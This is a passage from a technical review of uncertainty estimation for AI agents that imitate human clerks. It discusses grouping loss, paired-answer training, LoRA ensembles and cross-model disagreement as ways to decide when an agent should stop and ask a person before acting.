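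$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{KL}\le-\log_2\gamma_\delta \,\big|\, H(p)\le\delta\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar L}{-\log_2(1-\gamma_\delta)\;\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}.$$

Suppose there are two options, the average error is 0.2 bits, and the model gives its top option at least 99% probability on 80% of questions. On at least 96% of those confident questions, the error is no more than 0.015 bits. If the model is that confident on only 10% of questions, the guarantee covers only about 70% of them. The average must come from the same mix of questions the agent now faces. An agent that starts receiving a new kind of invoice can't rely on its average error on the old ones.

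The same argument applies to ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy and therefore a large error. Low mutual information is reassuring only if the individual models are accurate on average, since they may all agree on a wrong answer.

### When several answers are legitimate

Both guarantees fail once people may legitimately choose differently. For any prediction, the error is zero if the true answer distribution matches it. But people could also always give the answer that the model considers least likely. With $K$ options, that answer has a predicted probability of at most $1/K$, so the error is at least $\log_2 K$ bits. Suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to paying an invoice and 30% to holding it. The error is zero if clerks pay 70% of such invoices and hold the rest, and 1.74 bits if they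 always hold them. Any score computed from the 70/30 prediction alone is the same in both cases.

Designers can't calculate a prediction's error exactly because nobody knows in advance how much people's answers vary. If designers knew that the clerks split evenly over every invoice of a certain kind, they could calculate that a prediction of 99% has an error of 2.33 bits and a prediction of 50% has none. High confidence would then be the warning sign, and a gate that stops the agent at high entropy would stop it at the accurate prediction and let it act on the inaccurate one.

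High mutual information doesn't imply a large error either, because models that disagree about an invoice can still average to exactly the clerks' even split. The gate then stops an agent that would have imitated the clerks perfectly. One could argue that stopping was still sensible, because the models had no good reason to settle on 50% and the ensemble was right by luck.

These results apply to scores computed from a model's predictions. They do not cover scores that use other information, such as its activations. They also assume that the model has already been trained, and Tomov and colleagues conclude that developers should change the training itself.

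### Coins that a model cannot tell apart

Calibration doesn't solve the problem. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example about coins. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a bag, and half the flips land heads, so the model is calibrated. If all the coins are fair, its prediction is perfect. But if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, and the model can't tell which is which, its prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points for every coin.

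Statisticians call this kind of error *grouping loss*, because the model groups situations whose true probabilities differ. With squared error, it equals the variance of the true probabilities among situations that get the same calibrated prediction, which is 0 for the fair coins and 0.4² = 0.16 for the biased coins. The expected squared error of a single prediction is 0.25 in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test shows the same total for both. All of that error is irreducible for the fair coins, but for the biased coins only 0.09 is irreducible and the other 0.16 is grouping loss.

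One answer per situation can reveal some grouping loss if the situations share other features. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) calibrate a model's scores and then fit a decision tree to find groups where the scores are still too high or too low. They square the average deviation in each group, subtract the amount that chance would produce, and average the results over the groups. Suppose a model gives each of 200 invoices a 50% chance of payment, and clerks paid 90 of the 100 from local suppliers and 10 of the 100 from foreign ones. The average deviations are +0.4 and −0.4, so the estimated grouping loss is 0.16 minus a correction of about 0.001.

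Melo and colleagues applied this method to 27 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions based on US census data, for example about a person's income, where the available facts don't settle the answer. Even after calibration, the models were systematically overconfident or underconfident about groups defined by age, education and sex. Grouping loss was lower in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) had already found large differences between groups and proposed taking the groups into account when recalibrating a model's confidence.

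Grouping loss matters to a gate only where it changes the decision. Suppose an agent pays an invoice when it estimates more than a 50% chance that paying is right. It gives one invoice 55%, but similar invoices suggest the true figure is 25%. If wrongly paying and wrongly holding each carry a loss of 1, paying has an expected loss of 0.75 and holding 0.25, so the agent's error adds 0.5 to the expected loss. If similar invoices suggest 85% instead, the estimate is just as far off, but paying is the right decision and the error adds no loss. Melo and colleagues used an estimate of this added loss to decide when a small language model should escalate to a larger one. On the income questions, the combination was about 4% more accurate than the largest model alone, at about 30% of its cost. Escalating on low confidence didn't work, because the models were poorly calibrated.

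Such methods aren't always necessary. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives formulas for how much each kind of error worsens decisions. The formulas identify cases where recalibration alone achieves most of the possible improvement and cases where grouping loss dominates.

A tree can prove that a model has missed a pattern, but finding no grouping loss doesn't prove that the model has missed nothing, because the recorded features may not separate the two kinds of coin. The estimate approaches the full grouping loss only as the data grows without limit and the tree's groups become fine enough. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barber that this kind of limitation is unavoidable without assumptions about the data. If each situation occurs only once, any interval that reliably contains the true probability must also be wide enough to usually contain the answer, coded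 as 0 or 1, so no method can guarantee an interval of 45% to 55% for a fair coin.

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a finer test for ensembles and Bayesian models that still needs only one answer per situation. Among situations where the hypotheses give the same set of predictions, the average prediction must match the observed frequency. Hoarau proves that if a model passes this test, the spread of its hypotheses adds no information about the next answer beyond the average. But the test can't confirm that the spread is the right size. A model whose hypotheses all predict a 50% chance of heads for the biased coins has no spread, yet it passes because half of all their flips land heads.

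This result complicates evaluating gates on a benchmark that records one human answer per situation and checks whether the agent's action matched it. For a model that passes Hoarau's test, a gate on the spread can't prevent more mismatches than a gate on the averaged prediction. The gate on the spread can prevent actions that nobody would have taken, but a single recorded answer isn't enough to distinguish those from actions that another clerk might have taken.

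### Asking two people about the same case

Two independent answers per situation can show whether a model is uncertain because the situation is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray calls for a cast. If the scans are ambiguous, two doctors will disagree on about half of them. If each scan is clear to a doctor but not to the model, the two doctors will always agree. With only one opinion per scan, half the scans get a yes either way, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

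Johnson and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. They collect two independent human answers to each question and train the model to predict the first from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Seeing one person's answer helps the model predict another's only if the model doesn't already know the answer distribution. They compare this to copying from a neighbor, which doesn't help a student who knows the material.

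The amount of help gives the size of the error. Let $p(y)$ be the model's first prediction for an answer $y$, and let $p(y\mid y)$ be its prediction that a second person will give $y$ after one person has done so. Consider all the situations that the model can't tell apart. If it is calibrated, $p(y)$ is the average of the true probability $p^*(y)$ over them. The probability that two people both answer $y$ is $p(y)\,p(y\mid y)$, which must equal the average of $p^*(y)^2$, because the two answers are independent in each situation. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the variance of the true probability is

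$$V(y)\;=\;p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big].$$

This is the grouping loss for that answer, and the model can compute it before anyone acts. Johnson and colleagues also define a confidence score,

$$C(y)\;=\;\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)},$$

which is 1 if seeing the answer makes no difference and falls as the difference grows. The table applies both formulas to three bags of coins. In the second bag, a coin that has just landed heads has a 90% chance of being one that favors heads, so its chance of landing heads again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

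| Coins in the bag | Predicted chance of heads | After seeing one head | Variance $V$ | Confidence $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| half have two heads, half have two tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The same applies to the invoices without an order number. If the clerks are evenly split, knowing one clerk's decision doesn't help predict the next clerk's, and $C$ is 1. If the clerks follow a rule the model hasn't learned, one decision is enough to infer what the rule requires, and $C$ is 0.5. A gate on $C$ lets the agent act in the first case and stops it in the second, although the output probability is 50% in both.

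### The guarantee and its condition

Johnson and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the prediction differs from the true probability by more than $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases, where $V$ is the estimated variance. For example, if the model predicts 50% heads with a variance of 0.0005, setting $\beta = 0.05$ shows that at least 95% of such coins have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

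The other guarantee concerns actions that the demonstrator would never take. The probability that an answer $y$ is one of these is at most $1-C(y)$. This holds because $C(y)$ is the square of the average of $p^*(y)$, divided by the average of $p^*(y)^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that ratio can't exceed the share of situations in which $p^*(y)$ is above zero. The limit is exact for the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, since half the coins can never land heads. So if an agent acts only when $1-C(y)$ is below 0.05, at most 5% of its actions will be ones that no clerk would take.

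Unlike the pessimistic imitator's guarantees, these guarantees don't require the truth to be among a list of hypotheses. In a toy problem whose pattern the models were too simple to fit, Johnson and colleagues found that an ensemble and a Bayesian method both became confident in a wrong answer as the data grew. The uncertainty estimated by a model trained on pairs of answers matched that model's actual error.

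The guarantees require the model to be calibrated about pairs. For the second bag, it predicts two heads in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, so 41% of the coins that get this prediction must land heads twice. Ordinary training on pairs moves a model toward such calibration, given enough capacity and data, but doesn't ensure it. The guarantees also hold only on average over situations like those in the training data. The choice of whether and how to act must depend on the situation only through the model's predictions. Someone who submits invoices that are known to fool the agent breaks this requirement.

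When there are only two options, a set of held-out pairs can make up for poor calibration. Let the answers be 1 or 0, with $p$ the predicted probability of a 1 and $p^*$ the true probability. Because the two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, the expected value of $(y_1-p)(y_2-p)$ is the squared error, $(p^*-p)^2$. With a single answer, the expected value of $(y-p)^2$ is the squared error plus $p^*(1-p^*)$, and averaging can't separate the two terms. For coins with a prediction of 50%, the product is 0.25 when the flips match and −0.25 when they don't. It averages 0 for the fair coins and 0.16 for the second bag.

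Johnson and colleagues use this product to calculate how much to widen a model's reported variances. The resulting intervals hold with high probability for any model, even a badly calibrated one, but they can be wide, and the toy demonstration used a million pairs. A simpler check needs much less data. A firm whose agent gives many invoices a 50% chance of payment could have two clerks independently decide the same 400 of them. The average product would then have a standard error of about 0.0125, which is small enough to distinguish 0.16 from 0.

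Copying each recorded answer to make a pair doesn't work. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2025) that a model trained on such pairs recovers only the total uncertainty. Because the copies always match, the model can't tell a fair coin from one that has either two heads or two tails. Their main result extends the method from categories to numerical predictions, where the covariance between the two predicted answers measures the epistemic part. They tested it on synthetic data and on wind tunnel and acoustic measurements, since experimental scientists often repeat measurements anyway.

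Two answers determine the variance of the possible truths but not their full distribution. Suppose a third bag has 32% two-headed coins, 32% two-tailed coins and 36% fair coins. Like the second bag, it has an average of 50% and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of flips from the two bags look identical. But 32% of the coins in the third bag can't land heads. The limit of $1-C$ = 39% holds for both bags, but it is far too cautious for the second, where every coin can land heads. Because both bags are symmetrical, telling them apart takes at least four flips per coin.

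Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to any number of answers. With $k$ answers per situation, a model can estimate the first $k$ moments of the distribution of true probabilities. As $k$ grows, the estimated entropy split approaches the true one, on average over the situations the model can't tell apart. The data their procedure needs grows like the number of options to the power $k$. Four answers have 16 possible combinations for a yes-or-no question and 10,000 for a question with ten options.

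### Three experiments

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. More than 50 people assigned each one to one of ten categories. People disagreed about some of the photographs, and the task was to predict the share who chose each category. The researchers trained the networks on other photographs with three human labels each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and the other half for testing. They compared each network's reported variance with its actual squared error, and called the average mismatch the second-order calibration error.

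They also made a harder version by adding extra categories and scrambling the center of each picture. The table compares an ensemble of eight ordinary networks with two kinds of network trained on pairs. One kind is the same type as in the ensemble. The other, SNGP, is designed to be less certain about inputs far from its training data. All figures are sums over the categories.

| Method | Version | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error |
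|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | original | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | original | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| SNGP network, pairs | original | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Ensemble of eight | harder | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary network, pairs | harder | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| SNGP network, pairs | harder | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's estimated variance was about a quarter of its actual error on the original pictures. On the harder ones, its error almost tripled but its estimated variance didn't change, evidently because the eight networks failed in similar ways and so didn't disagree more. The comparison was fair in that the ensemble received the same human labels, though as separate examples instead of pairs. The SNGP network trained on pairs was as accurate as the ensemble, choosing the right category for 94.9% of the original pictures.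 Some networks trained on pairs produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers had to add a penalty to discourage them.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests for information about a given digit of pi. Each training answer was a true statement picked at random, such as that the digit is even, is a six, or has a three-letter name. Requests about early digits were more common, so the model learned those digits and had to guess at later ones.

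Output probability was misleading because every true statement has many alternatives. The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but it gave the sentence "That is 8" a probability of only 1.9%. It hadn't learned digit 2,506, but it gave "That's an even number" a higher probability, 2.5%. The confidence score $C$, by contrast, was 0.99 for the first statement and 0.53 for the second, close to the chance that an unknown digit is even. For the more specific guess that digit 2,506 is a six, $C$ was 0.29.

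The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below $1-C$, as the theorem predicts. A gate on $C$ let through more statements than gates based on total probability, probability corrected for length, or the number of samples with the same meaning, with the same or a lower share of false statements.

But $C$ was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Most statements with $C$ slightly above 1 were true, but a few garbled or self-contradictory ones had values of 10,000 or more. For example, the model once stated that the name of digit 236 has eight letters. Given that mistake as the first answer, it assigned an even lower probability to repeating it, so the ratio became very large. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend stopping whenever $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

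The last experiment is the closest to an agent's work. In Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, a player can take a shortcut across a lake to reach a goal, but one patch of the lake is unsafe and its position changes. The demonstrators always knew where it was and avoided it. The 85-million-parameter model could see the patch only half the time. An ordinary imitator would learn that people often cross the lake, and when it couldn't see the patch, it would cross at random and sometimes hit it.

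The researchers trained the model on pairs of routes from games with the patch in the same place. One person's route across the lake shows that that part of the ice is safe, so it makes a second crossing there more likely. When the patch was hidden, $C$ was therefore low for routes across the lake, and a gate that required $C$ to be within 0.05 of 1 kept only routes around the lake. When the patch was visible, the agent took the shortcut, although the gate occasionally rejected a safe route. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and report sample routes, not accident rates.

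### Obstacles to using pairs in large language models

The most obvious obstacle is that most text on the internet has only one author and one continuation. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs only for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that crowd workers can easily label the same item several times, and that a large model can generate as many answers as needed to train a smaller one. But some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient recovers, can be observed only once.

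The two answers in each pair must also be independent and concern the same situation, including facts that only the people can see. Suppose the clerks pay an invoice only if the goods have arrived, and the agent can't see the warehouse. If one clerk decides before the delivery and the other after it, their decisions will differ, and the agent will attribute the difference to free choice when the delivery caused it. If the second clerk copies the first, their decisions will match, and the agent will infer a hidden rule where there is none and ask needlessly.

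Collecting two human answers per situation is harder in longer tasks. Two people who start the same task may act differently at the first step and then face different situations, so developers would have to either record two complete trajectories from the same starting point or restore the same state before each decision. Restoring the state is easy in a grid game but difficult after someone has sent a real email.

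Calibration is also harder for long outputs, because the model has to assign accurate probabilities to pairs of whole texts. Even the model in the pi experiment, which wrote only short sentences, produced impossible scores. Instruction tuning may make calibration worse. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested usually gave a single answer even when several were correct, so their predictions no longer reflected the variety of answers. Johnson and colleagues add that their method may report uncertainty about parts of an answer that don't matter for the task. A gate could then stop an agent for being uncertain about the firm's preferred greeting, even when the agent is certain about whether to pay.

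No one appears to have published a test of the pair method on a large language model. The largest model in Johnson and colleagues' experiments is roughly a hundredth the size of the smallest models in Tomov and colleagues' main tests. In January 2026, Tomov and colleagues were still recommending this kind of training for future work.

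## Ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods: disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Most records contain only one human answer per situation, and nobody can compute the full posterior that the pessimistic imitator needs. To measure a language model's ignorance, researchers therefore usually build several models, or several versions of one model, and compare their predictions. The methods differ in what they vary between versions, which determines how much compute they take and which kinds of ignorance they can detect.

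### Training the same model several times

The simplest method is a deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times, with different random starting weights and data order, and average the predictions. Each run ends in a different solution, and many researchers treat these solutions as rough samples from the posterior. The networks should agree where the data settle the answer, but elsewhere their predictions can differ by chance. Ten networks take ten times as much compute and storage as one, so hardly anyone does this with large language models.

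However, some developers of open models have released several runs. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used these and small models of their own in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They estimated a model's error about the next token as the KL divergence from a larger reference model's prediction to the model's own. Among the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members ranked contexts by this error better than either entropy or a probe on the model's activations did. This is good evidence that disagreement tracks ignorance, but it concerns next-token predictions in ordinary text, and the reference model also has gaps in its knowledge.

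Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and here the developer leaves it on when the model is in use, so ten passes give ten slightly different predictions. In theory this approximates a posterior, but only crudely, because the developer sets the dropout rate by hand. The method requires no extra training, but the network has to run ten times for each prediction.

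### Varying only an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made ensembles of large models affordable. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have about 65,000. An ensemble consists of several such adapters, trained separately on the same examples and attached one at a time to a shared model.

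Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, did this with LLaMA-13b. The model took up 25 GB and each adapter 30 MB. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, five adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than one, whereas dropout helped only marginally. Retraining only the last layer five times took even fewer resources but was much less accurate, at 52% versus 83% on commonsense questions. The ensembles were poor at recognizing questions from unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of about 0.5 or less in some settings. But that test used the highest averaged probability as its score, so it provides little evidence about a gate based on disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) then interpreted such adapters as samples from a posterior, using Mistral-7b.

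For free text, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) has five adapters each write one answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and computes the semantic entropy of the five answers. This takes little compute but can make a split among the clerks look like ignorance. If three adapters give "pay" a probability of 51% and two give it 49%, three answers will be "pay" and two will be "hold". The semantic entropy is then 0.97 bits, although the mutual information is less than 0.001 bits. A gate on actions should compare the adapters' probabilities where they are available.

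Other methods learn a whole distribution over adapters:

- *Laplace* starts from one trained adapter and fits a bell curve around it. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the data, and wide where the data hardly constrain them.
- *BLoB* learns a mean and a variance for every weight in $A$ during training. Each prediction uses a fresh random draw, $W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma\,\epsilon)$. The training objective rewards fitting the data and penalizes moving far from a broad prior, so weights that the data don't constrain stay variable.
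- *ScalaBL* does the same for only $r$ numbers per adapter, where $r$ is the rank.
- *Training-free Bayesianization* (TFB) adds random noise to a finished adapter, as much as possible without lowering accuracy on a set of test questions beyond a tolerance. The size of the noise therefore depends on what those questions tolerate, which is not quite the same as what the training data leave open.

BLoB and ScalaBL are variational methods, which search a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *BaRA* (2026) extends this approach with an adapter whose rank depends on the input.

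Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared all these methods on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per prediction. On the question sets from earlier papers, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and TFB. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by one constant, fitted on held-out questions, before turning them into probabilities. When there are two options, this cannot change how predictions rank by certainty, so it can't help a gate distinguish the clerks' split from an unknown rule. A benchmark on which temperature scaling does as well as a posterior therefore doesn't test that distinction.

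The Bayesian methods did better with few training examples, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. They also assigned more uncertainty to their wrong answers about noisy medical images than an ordinary adapter did, though temperature scaling was again competitive.

The experiment closest to a gate let each method choose its own training examples. The task was to match a graph to its formula, and the model could request ten more labeled examples at a time. The Bayesian methods requested the examples on which their samples disagreed most, while the ordinary adapter requested those on which its entropy was highest. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace gave the right answers higher probability, and ScalaBL did especially well. But the methods differed in how the model learned from the examples as well as in how they chose them, and Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL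 benefited from having so few adjustable numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the value of choosing examples by disagreement.

### One network with a random input

An epistemic neural network avoids repeated passes through the large model. It adds a small network, the epinet, which takes a random number or vector $z$ as an extra input (*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, 2026). Each value of $z$ gives a different prediction for the same case, so one trained network acts as a family of hypotheses.

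*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) shows how this works with BERT, an early language model. The epinet takes BERT's final internal features and $z$ as input. One part has fixed random weights, so its output varies with $z$ from the start. The other part learns, and the two outputs are added together. Training makes the sum predict well for every likely $z$, which removes the variation where there are examples and should leave it elsewhere. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a similar method for reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The method trains several small networks on one model's features and penalizes each for moving far from its random starting weights.

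Both designs need one pass through the large model plus many passes through small networks. Their weakness is that all the small networks read the same features from the large model, so if those features don't record that an order number is missing, none of the small networks can detect it. The evidence on language models is limited and mostly concerns choosing training data. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which an epistemic neural network chose examples for fine-tuning and matched the performance of ordinary training while using half the data.

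Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, use one model without any additions. They estimate how much the probability $p$ of an output would vary if all the weights $\theta$ were slightly and equally uncertain:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \;\approx\; \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2$$

The right side is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights would change $p$. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. But when there are two options, the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which the score squares, so other things being equal the score is more than 600 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. Confident mistakes therefore tend to get low scores, as they do with entropy. On school mathematics and logic puzzles, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this score was slightly worse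 than entropy at predicting wrong answers.

### Comparing different language models

Developers can also build an ensemble from models that different companies have already trained. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposed a score that needs only the models' written answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) ran a full test of what appears to be the same method in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, a notice tagged ICLR 2026, apparently describes this method too.

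The method samples several answers from the agent's model and from the other models, and measures how similar in meaning each pair is, from 0 to 1. The epistemic score is the average similarity among the model's own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and the other models'. The aleatoric score is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers, and the total is the sum of the two. The table shows these scores for the invoice, where two answers count as similar only if they choose the same action.

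| Agent's chance of paying | Other models' chance of paying | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score works well in the first row, where the agent is confident in an answer that the other models contradict. It fails in the third row, where the other models follow the rule and the agent guesses. An agent that chooses evenly between two options matches half of any other model's answers, so its epistemic score is always zero. Mutual information computed from the same answers would distinguish the second row from the third. With one other model, it is 0 bits in the second row and 0.31 bits in the third.

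Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks, and their results fit this pattern. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The difference shrank as the aleatoric score rose.

The total score performed best. Two answers from each of the five models take about as much compute as ten answers from one, and on average the total score had a higher AUROC than the aleatoric score on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

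These gains don't show that the epistemic score alone makes a better gate. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. On seven of the ten tasks, the epistemic score alone did worse than the aleatoric score alone. The total score did best on all ten, but it can't distinguish a split among the clerks from ignorance in the agent, as the last two rows of the table show.

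The method works best when a question has one right answer that models phrase similarly. It does poorly on summaries because models can write good summaries that differ, and the score counts the differences as ignorance. The same problem arises for an agent when clerks could legitimately make different choices.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) offers a version that takes less compute. A second model reads the first model's answer and computes how probable it is, without generating any text. But this is still an output probability, just from a different model, so it will also be low when the clerks are split.

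### Varying the question instead of the model

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) splits uncertainty in a way that looks similar but measures something else. Another language model first rewrites the user's question into up to ten clearer versions. For example, a question about who has won the most World Series becomes one about teams and one about players. The agent's model answers each version ten times, and a separate program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

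To measure the spread of $n$ answers, the method puts their pairwise similarities into a matrix, divides it by $n$, and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is called the von Neumann entropy in quantum physics. If half the answers have one meaning and the other half have an unrelated one, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as semantic entropy. If the two meanings have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The method can therefore account for partial agreement, whereas semantic entropy must put the answers in either one group or two.

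The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The average entropy within each clarified question is called epistemic, and the rest, which comes from differences between the clarified questions, is called aleatoric. The epistemic term therefore measures the variation that remains once the question is clear, not disagreement between models or hypotheses. If the clerks split evenly between two answers on a clear invoice, a model that imitates them well has an epistemic term of 1 bit, and a gate on that term would stop it needlessly.

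Walha and colleagues tested the aleatoric term on ambiguous questions and the total on wrong answers, with good results on both, but did not test the epistemic term separately. Their formula could also be applied to answers grouped by model instead of by clarified question. The term for differences between groups would then be a version of mutual information that accounts for meaning.

### Do ignorant models disagree?

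All methods that compare models assume that models will guess differently when they lack knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

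Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from a person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This task is closer to imitating clerks, and the result suggests that models tend to depart from human judgment in the same direction. The models in an ensemble would then agree with each other while misjudging what people do.

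Shared errors harm voting more than they harm a gate that stops on disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so some model dissented in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. A gate that stopped at any dissent would catch those errors, though it would also stop whenever one weak model made a mistake. It would still miss an error if every model gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

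How often models share errors depends on the task. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that a single model often repeats the same fault across several programs, but that different models usually produce different faults. Patterns of error are not always evidence of missing knowledge, because a shared random seed can also make a model's answers to different questions right or wrong together (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, 2026).

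Models that differ only in their adapters have more in common than separately trained models do. In the LLaMA-13b ensembles, each adapter had 6 million trainable weights, less than 0.05% of the model's total. Earlier, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that disagreement between reward models fine-tuned from one language model was only weakly correlated with their errors. Choosing training examples by this disagreement was no better than choosing at random. Shared pretraining was the suspected cause.

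Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much sharing reduces an ensemble's diversity. They trained small models that split off from a common ancestor partway through training and then trained on the remaining data in different orders. Models that split halfway through disagreed about 63% less than fully separate models. LoRA adapters had a half to a quarter of the disagreement of fully trained branches that split off at the same point. For the split they tested, at 62.5% of training, their fitted formula implies that adapters keep roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between separate models.

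Developers can recover some of this diversity. *POETS* (2026) gets more diverse adapters by raising the rank from 16 to 256 and giving each adapter a different random weighting of the data. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains adapters jointly so that they can represent conflicting preferences. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of farm image segmentation, adapters trained on randomly altered images had even higher mutual information than fully fine-tuned networks. But more disagreement isn't necessarily more informative. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded models for differing, disagreement rose mainly because each model had become worse.

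Sharing a base model may also matter less for an agent than these figures suggest. If the firm's rule can be learned only from the fine-tuning examples, separately trained adapters can still give different answers about it. They are much less likely to disagree about a fact that the shared model learned wrongly. This difference would fit Samplawski and colleagues' finding that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model has learned little about the task and there are few examples.

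### Whether disagreement vanishes in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, raised a further worry, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. If half of all trained models give payment 99% and half give it 1%, single models disagree strongly, with a mutual information of 0.92 bits. But if the models are averaged in groups of 100 and each group is treated as one predictor, nearly every group predicts about 50%, and the mutual information between groups is only about 0.007 bits. Averaging adds no information about the right answer. It moves the disagreement between models inside each group's prediction, where the entropy formula counts it as variation among the clerks. Kirsch suggests that a large network may average over many internal parts in the same way.

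He found that disagreement fell as networks that classify handwritten digits got wider, and he recovered most of the lost disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one. His experiments included no language models, and he doesn't claim to have proved that internal averaging is the cause. Falling disagreement did not always make the score less useful, because a gate depends on how the score ranks cases, and developers can lower the threshold. The wider digit networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

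Ravanbakhsh and colleagues supply the best answer for language models. They split the average member's avoidable error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average member's error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{removed by averaging}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{still left}}$$

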